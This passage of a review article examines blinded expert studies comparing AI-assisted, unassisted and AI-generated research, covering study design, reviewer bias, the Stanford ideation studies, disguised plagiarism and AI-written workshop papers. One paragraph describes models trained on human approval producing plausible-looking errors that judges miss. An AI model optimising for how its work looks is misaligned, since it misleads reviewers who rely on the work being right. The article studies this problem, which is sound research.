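# Blinded expert review of AI-assisted and unassisted AI safety research

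## What a blinded comparison of safety research measures

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and what developers can do about it. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Safety researchers now use AI systems in this work to look for objections, write code, run experiments and draft text. It is hard to tell whether this improves the work, and blinded expert review is one way to find out. Some researchers work with AI and others without it, a panel of experts scores the results without knowing which are which, and the organisers compare the scores.

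Suppose two researchers of similar experience each get two working days to write five pages on the same question: if a developer trains a model to answer honestly wherever people can check its answers, is there good reason to expect honesty where they cannot? One researcher uses a language model to search for counterexamples and tidy her draft, while the other has no access to AI. Both write competent pieces but reach different conclusions. There is no answer key to mark them against, because the question concerns cases that people cannot check, but an organiser can ask people who know the subject how good each piece is. A single pair would prove little, since the two researchers differ in much besides their tools, so a real study needs many pairs.

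### Work without an answer key

Some safety research can be scored with public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Such benchmarks exist for failures such as deception and sycophancy, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used them to score AI agents that did alignment research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Conceptual writeups and interpretability findings are harder to score this way.

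A conceptual writeup argues, defines or analyses something that no experiment directly settles. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some research by whether a number goes up, and what he calls normal science by experiments and mathematics. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside this category because predictions and formal methods could test it. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research in alignment include threat models, attempts to formalise agency, and overall strategies for building advanced AI safely.

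Expert scoring of such work rests on the assumption that people can grade an argument while they still disagree about its conclusion. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) defend that assumption and give examples in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. One example concerns the long-running philosophical dispute over whether purely factual premises can yield a conclusion about what ought to happen. The dataset includes an attempt to derive one: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A first critic objects that the opening premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and three experts gave it overall scores between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critic finds the hidden "ought" in the claim that all her beliefs,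 including moral ones, are true, and the same experts scored that objection between 0.95 and 1.

This is a clear-cut case, but raters differ on other critiques, even though the critiques are far shorter than a research writeup. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the dataset builders' estimate that even an ideal judge's ratings would correlate with the experts' average at only about 0.85, because the expert ratings are noisy. Carlsmith grants that philosophers often agree on what counts as top-quality work, but he thinks people have a weaker record of evaluating conceptual research than of evaluating research in the sciences.

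*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) also uses the expert ratings. The index combines three tests of AI models: how closely a model's ratings of arguments match the experts', whether its stated beliefs are logically consistent, and how well it answers multiple-choice questions in decision theory. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The index is the nearest thing to a benchmark for conceptual safety work, but it includes no finished writeups or human researchers. A model that judges arguments well may or may not help its users much.

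An interpretability finding is a claim about which internal parts or representations of a model produce some behaviour. Carlsmith counts such work as empirical, and experiments help a great deal, but they do not always settle which explanation is right. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined a component of a small language model that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word fragment just before the current one. Across 150 text samples, the component attended most to the previous fragment in only 42% of cases. Experts can reasonably disagree about how consistently a component must do this for the label to apply, and therefore about whether the label is wrong here.

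One could instead score a finding by how well it matches a published explanation. Any mistake in that explanation would carry over into the score, and as Haklay and colleagues show, a language model may have memorised the explanation rather than worked it out. This method also can't score a new finding, which has no published explanation to match. Researchers have exact answers for some artificial models because they compile those models from programs whose structure they already know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds a benchmark on such models, but notes that memorisation remains a concern for naturally trained ones.

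### Assisted, unassisted and AI-generated work

An output is the document under review, together with any code and figures. It is AI-assisted if a human researcher made it and was allowed to use AI systems for the research, the writing or both. It is unassisted if a human researcher made it and was not allowed to use AI systems. It is AI-generated if an AI system made it with little or no human contribution to the content. Each group in a comparison is called an arm. A researcher who was allowed to use AI but hardly did still belongs to the assisted arm.

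Unassisted work has become scarce. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the AI-use statements of 160 randomly drawn submissions to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that requires such statements. In 61 papers AI had helped at most with the text and similar chores, in 37 it had also helped with code, and in another 37 it had helped with ideas, analysis or interpretation. In 24 it had done some of the research largely on its own. One paper mentioned AI only as part of its method, and none reported using no AI. An organiser who wants an unassisted arm will therefore probably have to create one. "Assisted" can mean anything from a grammar check to an agent that ran the experiments, so an average over the assisted arm means little until readers know what AI did in those papers.

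Most published studies compare AI-generated work with human work, rather than assisted work with unassisted work. The Stanford studies of research ideas did so, as did *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), in which ten experts rated five AI-generated papers alongside fifteen by human authors. These studies provide evidence on whether an AI system can replace a researcher, which is a different question from whether a researcher does better work with the system's help. An AI system that writes poor papers might still list the one objection that saves its user from a mistake, while users of a system that writes good papers might ignore its best suggestions and accept its worst.

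Studies in other fields have compared work done with and without AI assistance. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 physicians each worked through six clinical cases: two with conventional references, two with an AI chat system, and two with any resource they liked. An automated grader scored all their plans against the same expert rubrics. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), some teaching assistants received AI-drafted feedback on student homework and others did not. Three course experts then compared the final feedback without knowing which teaching assistants had received drafts. Both designs make the right comparison, but their results do not carry over to safety research, where tasks are longer and experts agree less on what a good answer looks like.

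### Random assignment and blinding

If researchers chose whether to use AI, those who chose it might also be stronger or more motivated, and their scores would reflect that. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance before the work starts, and chance differences matter less as the number of researchers grows. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats random assignment as the basis for any claim that access to AI caused a difference, provided that people in the control group do not use AI anyway.

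Blinding happens later, during scoring. It keeps reviewers from knowing which arm an output came from, in order to remove two biases.

Reviewers who know whether AI was used may be prejudiced for or against the work. For *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people and 13 AI models judged literary passages by Raymond Queneau and versions written by GPT-4, with a true authorship label, a false one or none. The label alone shifted judgements, and the same feature could count for or against a passage depending on the supposed author. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a preregistered test with 254 readers of very short stories, found no reliable average effect of the label.

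Evidence from settings closer to research is mixed. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed paper abstracts to 69 readers with machine learning expertise. The readers could not reliably tell which abstracts a language model had written or edited, but they tended to rate abstracts higher when they believed a human had written them. This may be partly because readers who disliked an abstract concluded that a machine wrote it. The abstracts they liked best were in fact written by humans and edited by a model. Leysen and colleagues tested AI reviewers and found that they gave lower ratings when a statement attributed all of the work to AI, but no significant penalty when it disclosed help with writing, code or research. They know of no study that tests whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. The size and direction of any bias for or against AI-assisted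 safety work are therefore unknown, and blinding is attractive partly because organisers don't have to measure that bias first.

The other bias comes from knowing who the author is. ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018, and *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021), an analysis of 5,027 submissions, shows that scores for the most prestigious authors then fell significantly. That is a before-and-after comparison, but *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding names lowered acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. Random assignment offers some protection because it splits famous authors evenly between the arms on average, but with ten authors per arm, one well-known name can still change the result. A name can also reveal the arm if reviewers know that the author never uses AI. Removing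 names may not be enough in a field as small as alignment, because reviewers frequently recognise senior authors even in larger fields, as *Prestige over merit* notes.

### What the difference in scores estimates

Suppose every researcher has *T* hours. For a given researcher and question, let *A* be the average expert score her output would receive if she worked with AI, and *U* the average if she worked without it. The study is meant to estimate the average of *A* − *U* over all the researchers and questions it covers. Nobody can observe both values, because a researcher who has already written on a question no longer comes to it fresh. With random assignment, the assisted arm's mean score minus the unassisted arm's is an unbiased estimate of that average. If the means are 6.8 and 6.0 on a ten-point scale, the estimated effect of access to AI is 0.8 points of expert-judged quality.

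The 0.8 applies only to those researchers, questions, reviewers and scoring criteria, that AI system and that *T*. It also reflects only the outputs that people produced. In the homework study, feedback was optional, and the experts saw only pairs in which both students had received some. Their comparison therefore could not detect an effect of AI on whether people wrote feedback at all. A safety study has the same limitation if some researchers give up before the deadline.

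A paper can be judged good and still be wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research contains many tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether that does not exist, and a panel of them would have scored papers on that assumption. Developers also train AI models on human approval, which pushes the models towards output that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be those that people miss. Plausible mistakes can fool a judge. Claude Opus 4 gave the failed objection about Aunt Dahlia 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness, though human experts caught the mistake. On a harder question, experts might miss such mistakes, and the assisted arm could score 0.8 points higher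 while containing more undetected errors than the unassisted arm. Bowkis and colleagues present an argument without measurements, and they write about research by AI agents, whereas in assisted work a human author has at least a chance to catch the error first.

Measuring how useful research turns out to be requires evidence collected later. The ICLR analysis, for example, went on to compare how often other researchers cited papers that the conference had rejected under each reviewing policy. Early impressions can be a poor guide. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, describe a benchmark of machine learning methods on which novelty ratings had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the methods performed. They add that performance does not measure novelty either.

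Speed drops out of the scores altogether unless somebody records the hours. Three invented studies of the question about honesty show why this matters.

| Invented study | Unassisted arm | Assisted arm | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works exactly 16 hours | 6.0 | 6.8 | Higher quality in equal time |
| Researchers stop when satisfied | 6.0 after 16 hours | 6.0 after 8 hours | Equal quality in half the time |
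| Researchers stop when satisfied | 6.0 after 16 hours | 6.8 after 24 hours | Higher quality, with AI and extra time mixed together |

An organiser who looked only at the scores would report that AI made no difference in the middle study, although it saved each researcher a working day. In the last study, they would attribute a 0.8-point gain to AI, although eight more hours of work without AI might have produced the same gain.

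The first result can't be converted into the second either. The 16-hour study measures the difference in quality after a fixed time, and the middle study measures the difference in time needed to reach a fixed quality. If assisted researchers reached in eight hours the quality that unassisted researchers reached in 16, but then stopped improving, they would save half their time, yet the 16-hour study would find no difference in quality. Comparisons can change with the time allowed in practice too. Zhang and colleagues note that on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that human experts also attempted in eight-hour sessions, the relative performance of people and AI agents depended on how much time they had.

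## What blinded reviews of AI and human research ideas found

An expert can review a research idea in about half an hour, because it is only a proposal of a few pages for a project that nobody has carried out yet. Researchers have therefore been able to collect hundreds of blind reviews of ideas. Most of these ideas were AI-generated or human, not AI-assisted, but the reviews show how experts judge machine-written proposals and how well their first judgements hold up.

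### The Stanford ideation study

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tested whether a large language model (LLM) can propose research ideas as good as those of experts. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means wording a model's instructions to improve its performance without further training. They chose this area of natural language processing (NLP) partly because it needs little computing power, so that other people could later carry out the ideas.

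For the human arm, 49 researchers each wrote one idea. Most were PhD students, and all had published at least one paper at a major AI venue. They had ten days to write and spent an average of 5.5 hours. Each received $300, and the five ideas that scored best earned a further $1,000.

Each writer picked one of seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, mathematics or uncertainty. For every human idea, an AI agent supplied ideas on the same topic, so both arms had the same mix of topics. Otherwise, a difference in scores might have reflected only a difference in topics. Safety accounted for five ideas in each arm, too few to analyse separately.

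The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It retrieved related papers and wrote 4,000 short seed ideas per topic, only about 200 of which were distinct. It expanded the distinct ideas into full proposals and ranked them in a five-round tournament, in which the model judged which of two proposals was better. The top-ranked proposals formed the AI arm. Because the model was an imperfect judge, the first author, Chenglei Si, also chose 49 proposals by hand from the agent's output for a third arm. Only 17 of these were also in the AI arm.

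The human writers and the AI agent used the same proposal template, which ran from a problem statement to a fallback plan, and a language model rewrote every proposal in a common style. Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews. They were paid $25 per review and had a week to finish. Each idea received two to four reviews, and every reviewer saw at least one human idea and one AI idea. Twenty-four of the reviewers had also written ideas, but nobody reviewed their own idea or one from their own institution.

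*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* gives these average scores per idea, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Criterion | Human | AI | AI, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Novelty was the only criterion on which both AI arms scored significantly higher than the human arm. The hand-picked AI ideas also scored significantly higher on excitement, but their overall lead of 0.63 fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06). The agent's own top choices scored almost the same overall as the human ideas. Reviewers therefore found the AI ideas more novel and about as good overall, which does not show that AI has better ideas than experts.

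The hand-picked arm is the closest to AI assistance, since a person chose among many machine suggestions. Its ideas scored about half a point higher overall than those the agent chose itself, which suggests that human selection may help. But the published tests compare each AI arm with the human arm, not with each other. The selections were also all made by one person who had designed the study and was not a typical user.

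Selection also complicates the comparison with people. Each human writer submitted one idea, but the agent submitted the best of a large pool. Zhang and colleagues recommend that expert comparisons report how many ideas a system generated and how it selected among them, because both determine which proposals reach the reviewers. An assisted researcher who asks for 200 suggestions and keeps one has a similar advantage, so studies of assistance should record this selection too.

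The human baseline was modest. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 writers said they had thought of their idea on the spot. On average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, close to their median. Their overall average score of 4.69 was also below the midpoint of the scale. Researchers normally spend months only on the ideas they like best, so ideas produced in an afternoon are a weak comparison, and the study can't show that the agent matched experts at their best. This matters less in a comparison of assisted and unassisted work, where both groups would be people working under the same limits.

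### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ideas from the first study still looked promising after researchers had carried them out. Participants named their preferred topics, and the organisers randomly assigned each of them an anonymised idea on one of those topics. Forty-three people finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, for $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. They wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, and earned $50 for each.

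The table shows how the same ideas scored before and after. The changes come from unrounded scores.

| Criterion | Human: before | after | change | AI: before | after | change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

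Before anyone carried out the ideas, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria. After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every criterion and ended up lower than the human ideas' scores. But when each idea is counted as one data point, none of these final differences is statistically significant. The results are strong evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

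Early scores were also weak predictors of which individual ideas would do well. Scores from the two rounds were weakly correlated on most criteria. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was moderately negative, so the proposals reviewers found more exciting tended to become less exciting papers.

The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. In the first round, reviewers often assumed that the proposed method would work and scored it accordingly. One said that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and would depend entirely on the experiments. Once there were results, nearly all reviewers took them into account. For example, the AI idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks" received a low overall score because it did not clearly beat a basic prompt that asked for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing baselines, heavy computing requirements and methods that would not generalise, which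 reviewers of the proposals alone had almost entirely overlooked.

The people carrying out the projects could adjust experimental details but not the core method, and they made about three changes per idea for both AI and human ideas. Most changes were minor, but in six AI projects and none of the human ones, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One of these proposals had included ratings by native speakers and cultural experts, which first-round reviewers had liked very much. The finished project used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer marked it down for that. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without the six projects, and the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

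Different people carried out the AI and human ideas, which could have affected the result. Those given AI ideas had written a median of 11 papers, compared with 5 for those given human ideas, and rated themselves as more familiar with their topic (3.4 compared with 2.9 out of 5). They also spent less time on the work, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. Differences of this size are unsurprising when only 43 people finish. Greater experience should have helped the AI ideas, while shorter hours may have hurt them. The hours may also depend on the idea, because people have little reason to continue with a method that plainly fails. Reviewers gave both groups 3.58 out of 5 for code quality and nearly equal scores for faithfulness to the original idea, so careless execution probably does not explain the result.

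Dropout is harder to rule out as an explanation. Of the 66 people who began, 23 did not finish. Si and colleagues attribute one of these cases to a vague and infeasible idea and the rest to personal reasons, but people may be more likely to quit for personal reasons when a project is going badly.

Luck in the first round probably explains part of the fall, because scores that are high partly by chance tend to drop when the same ideas are scored again, and low ones tend to rise. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, above the averages of 5.48 and 5.57 for the ideation study's two AI arms. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, below the 5.10 average for the whole human arm. If chance accounted for all of these deviations, it would explain at most about 0.8 points, or less than half, of the 1.83-point difference between the changes in the AI and human scores.

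Another possible explanation is that the agent chose its proposals based on a language model's assessment of how good they were on paper, which can favour ideas that read well over ideas that work. A researcher who asks an AI system for its most promising suggestions selects ideas in much the same way.

The 24 AI projects partly resemble AI-assisted work, because a person did everything after the AI supplied the idea. But the participants had to keep that idea, while someone who uses AI by choice can drop a suggestion after a day of poor results. Their results are therefore a better guide to what happens when people follow AI suggestions uncritically than when they choose among them.

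Only six of the 43 projects were about safety, two from human ideas and four from AI ideas. Si and colleagues published eight randomly selected projects as examples, including three on safety. A human idea for imitating the removal of knowledge from a model scored 5.3 overall, and two AI ideas for making models more robust scored 4.8 and 4.5. All three scored above the average for their group, but three projects are too few to support a conclusion. They were methods that an experiment could test within three months. Many interpretability findings can be checked in a similar way, because someone can rerun the experiment or try the explanation on new inputs. This usually isn't possible for a conceptual writeup about future AI systems, so if reviewers overrate one at first, the mistake may never be corrected.

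### Close copies of existing work

The AI ideas' clearest advantage in the ideation study was novelty, which reviewers can easily misjudge because a method looks new to anyone who has not read the paper it comes from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore asked 13 NLP experts to assume that AI-generated research documents contained plagiarism and to search for the sources.

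The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with a slightly cheaper version of the Stanford agent, four proposals that the Stanford team had published as examples, and ten sample papers from The AI Scientist, a system that generates whole papers. They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy). A 5 meant that every part of the method corresponded to something in one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the researchers who wrote the suspected sources and adjusted the score according to their replies.

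After this check, seven documents (14%) scored 5 and five (10%) scored 4, which together make up the 24% that Gupta and Pruthi report as plagiarised. Including claims that no source author confirmed raises the figure to 36%. The lower figure is safer because six of the 18 documents with a verified score ended up below 4.

Two of the four Stanford examples were among the confirmed cases. One of them, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answer. It matched a published method step by step but used new names, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". The researchers who wrote the earlier paper agreed that it was a copy. Gupta and Pruthi point out that the Stanford reviewers had not identified the copying. Those reviewers linked to existing papers in 80 of their 298 reviews to argue that a method was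 not new, but they had about half an hour per review, and nobody had told them to expect disguised copies.

The agent's plagiarism check did not help much either. It searched for similar papers, asked a language model to compare them with the proposal, and discarded only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested the method on proposals that another model had deliberately copied from known papers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it caught 51% of them. When they gave the same model the source paper, it recognised 89% of the copies, so finding the source was evidently harder than recognising the match.

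The study did not include human-written proposals, so it is unclear whether 24% is more than the same suspicious experts would have found in proposals by PhD students, who also reinvent and borrow ideas. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling experts to presume plagiarism may push them to find it. Source authors may also be quick to see their own work in somebody else's. The true rate could also be higher than 24%, because low scores received no second check and a busy expert can miss a source.

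Most of the documents were not close copies, so the finding does not overturn the novelty result. But it does mean that an ordinary novelty score depends partly on what the reviewer has read. In safety research too, an AI-assisted researcher may unknowingly submit an old argument in new vocabulary. A blinded study can reduce this risk by having reviewers search for earlier versions of each submission's main claim, with the same instructions and amount of time for both arms.

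### Results with newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in June 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use newer models, but their results conflict, and none of those described here repeats the two-stage Stanford design.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers generally preferred AI solutions to human ones. They extracted research problems from submissions to ICLR 2026, had open-weight models propose solutions without looking anything up, and asked 20 AI researchers to compare those with the solutions in the papers. Each researcher judged eight anonymised pairs, some of which compared two AI systems. Excluding ties, reviewers preferred the AI solution to the paper's in 73.5% of comparisons on whether it would solve the problem and in 65.2% on originality. There was no clear difference on feasibility.

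However, the set-up gave the AI an advantage. A language model had condensed each paper's abstract into a short problem statement, and the AI solutions, which had gone through rounds of automated criticism, answered exactly that statement. The human authors had worked on their original problem, which the statement may have captured only in part. The reviewers also judged whether a proposal would plausibly work, and that kind of judgement proved unreliable when people carried out the Stanford ideas.

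*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers rated AI research proposals below human papers. Six models read the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals in four areas of computer science. Eleven reviewers then assessed 96 of these proposals and 96 human papers from 2026 without knowing which were which, with two reviews per document. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored lower than the papers by 4 points on presentation, 9 on contribution, 11 overall and 20 on expected success. Half of the proposals had no counterpart among the human papers, and reviewers gave these an even lower chance of success. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that these proposals were weak directions and not missed opportunities. That conclusion rests on forecasts, because nobody carried the proposals out.

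Scores varied widely among the six models. Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, scored 22.5 overall, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from July 2026, scored 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. DeepSeek's proposals scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success. Each model's score is based on only 16 proposals. Most of the six were also small or fast models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

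The blinding was also weak. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers as AI-generated, so prejudice against AI could explain some of the gap. Expert reviewers also recognised most of the AI-written proposals in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026).

Much of the disagreement with the Stanford ideation study may come from how the human ideas were produced. The Stanford writers came up with an idea on request in a few hours. The researchers in *IdeaTaste* had chosen their own projects, done the work and written it up. People tend to abandon failing projects before writing them up, so these ideas had already been tested in practice, unlike the AI proposals.

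Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, used a similarly demanding baseline. They had language models reconstruct the research questions behind highly cited computer science papers, then compared these with questions that models generated from the same background literature. Domain experts preferred the questions from the real papers and found many of the generated ones narrow or tied to a single source. Language models acting as judges preferred the generated questions, and more strongly when they saw both kinds together.

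A study needs a human arm even if it collects many reviews. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 double-blind comparisons by active researchers to rank AI systems by the ideas they generate. Its rankings can help an organiser choose a system for the assisted arm, but they don't show whether researchers do better with that system than without it.

None of these studies focuses on AI safety. For *TASTE*, however, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to judge pairs of safety proposals, to test AI models as judges. They had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about. On that basis, they estimate that people agree on 77% of the 92 pairs in their set. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the human preferences on 60% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Experts can thus judge safety proposals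 with some consistency, at least in clear cases, and a language model is a poor substitute for them.

### Proposals written with an AI partner

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing assisted and unassisted ideas. Thirty-five student teams, some working with AI and others made up only of people, wrote one-page proposals on set questions in NLP and machine learning. They revised them a week later, which made 70 proposals counting both versions. Human reviewers rated the AI teams' proposals 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. Revision raised the overall score by an average of 0.18 points, with no significant difference in improvement between the two kinds of team.

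The result is weaker evidence about AI assistance than it seems. Both kinds of team worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so any difference between them could come from the questions, and Chen and colleagues describe their estimates as associations. The questionnaire records also place 19 participants in the AI condition and 31 in the human one, although the two conditions had almost the same number of proposals, so the AI system seems to have replaced a teammate in many teams. If so, equal scores would mean that one student with AI did about as well as two students together, which could be a real benefit. A safety study meant to measure what AI adds should keep the number of people the same in both arms.

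Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the proposals. It gave the AI teams 3.94 overall and the human teams 3.76, a statistically significant difference. Human reviewers gave the AI teams 3.45 and the human teams 3.41. An organiser who used GPT-4.1 instead of human reviewers would have reported a benefit that the human reviewers did not find.

Scoring proposals one at a time also hides repetition. The Stanford agent produced about 200 distinct ideas in 4,000 attempts. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of AI proposals were about three-quarters as spread out in meaning as the titles of human papers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorts ideas by type and shows that ideas from several LLMs cluster around connecting existing lines of work, while human papers are more varied. If twenty assisted researchers all took the same objection from the same model,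 a reviewer who saw only one of their writeups might reasonably call the objection original. The organisers would notice the repetition only if they compared the writeups within each arm.

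## What expert reviews of finished AI-written work found

Reviewers of a finished paper can see its results, which removes one reason reviewers overrated the AI ideas in the Stanford studies. But reviewing a paper takes longer than reviewing an idea, so studies of finished papers are small. In the four studies described here, human reviewers read between two and ten AI-written papers, and in two of them the reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers.

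### Three papers at a workshop

The AI Scientist is a system that generates an idea, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. Its developers tested it by submitting papers it had written to ordinary peer review. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) first reported the test, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes it in more detail.

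With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three AI-written papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes negative results. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers, on a training technique that had not worked as hoped, received two weak accepts and an accept (scores of 6, 6 and 7), which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as agreed in advance. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

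The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. If each AI paper had the usual 70% chance of acceptance, exactly one of the three would be accepted about 19% of the time. If each had only a 10% chance, this would happen about 24% of the time. The result therefore doesn't distinguish a system that writes typical workshop papers from one that rarely writes an acceptable paper.

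Peer review decisions also depend heavily on chance. In 2021 NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Yamada and colleagues report that one committee accepted 206 of these papers, and the other accepted only 99 of those 206.

The reviewers also saw only papers that people had selected. At each stage the team chose what to take forward:

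| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts for the chosen idea | Write-ups produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise calibration | 25 (same pool) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The team submitted three of 37 write-ups, which came from a pool of 161 ideas. They checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and matched the idea, and whether the citations and figures were in order. Nobody edited the text. Yamada and colleagues argue that this filtering only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with many worse ones. That is true, and it supports their claim that an AI system can write a paper that passes review. But judging how good the system's papers usually are would also require scores for the other 34 write-ups.

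Human selection makes the test a little closer to one of assisted work, as it did for the hand-picked ideas in the Stanford ideation study. But the people selecting couldn't repair a weak argument or add a missing experiment, and much of the benefit of assistance might come from combining such repairs with the AI's suggestions.

The human submissions are the weakest part of the comparison, because they were whatever people sent in, on topics of their own and after unknown amounts of work. The test shows how three selected papers compared with the other submissions to one workshop, which is much less than a controlled study of human and AI authors would show. The team's own researchers, who knew the three papers were AI-written, judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

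### Medical papers on a single task

*Towards a Medical AI Scientist* has a better-matched comparison, because all 20 papers address the same task, grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Five papers came from the AI system. The other 15 were human papers, five each from MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference, and two other conferences, ISBI and BIBM. The organisers found the human papers by keyword search and gave priority to highly cited ones.

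Each of the ten reviewers had more than five years of experience as a first author in AI for healthcare. In a double-blind review, they scored every paper from 1 to 5 on novelty, coherence, coverage of experiments, clarity and reproducibility. The organisers removed the conference templates, fonts and layouts from the human papers to hide the source. The AI papers' scores were broadly similar to the human papers', with a modest gap in coverage (3.44 compared with 3.68).

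The abstract makes the stronger claim that the AI papers consistently surpassed those from ISBI and BIBM. The clearest support for this comes from a language model used as an automated reviewer, which scored the papers separately from the experts on a scale from 0 to 10. Its average score was 4.60 for the AI papers, compared with 4.86 for MICCAI, 4.06 for BIBM and 3.74 for ISBI.

Choosing human papers by citations weakens the blinding, because specialists are likely to have read the most cited papers on a task they work on and can still recognise a method or a set of results after the template is removed. It also favours the AI papers, because highly cited papers tend to be older, and a method that was new when it appeared may look ordinary to someone scoring novelty today. However, citation rank may also have picked out unusually strong human papers, which would favour the human side. It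 is hard to say which effect is larger. A random sample of recent, little-known papers would have avoided most of these problems.

The five criteria do not measure whether the paper's conclusions are correct or its method works well. The system's developers acknowledge that its methods do not reach state-of-the-art performance and that its experiments lack depth. The experts' scores can still be accurate on all five criteria.

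Five papers from one system on one task are also a narrow sample. The paper mentions one other success, a manuscript accepted by the International Conference on AI Scientists (ICAIS 2025). That conference had an automated review pipeline, and *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the pipeline's decisions. In that study, the pipeline accepted ten of 37 AI-generated papers. Human reviewers then rated those ten mostly between borderline reject and reject, and flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations.

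### Reviewers who knew the source

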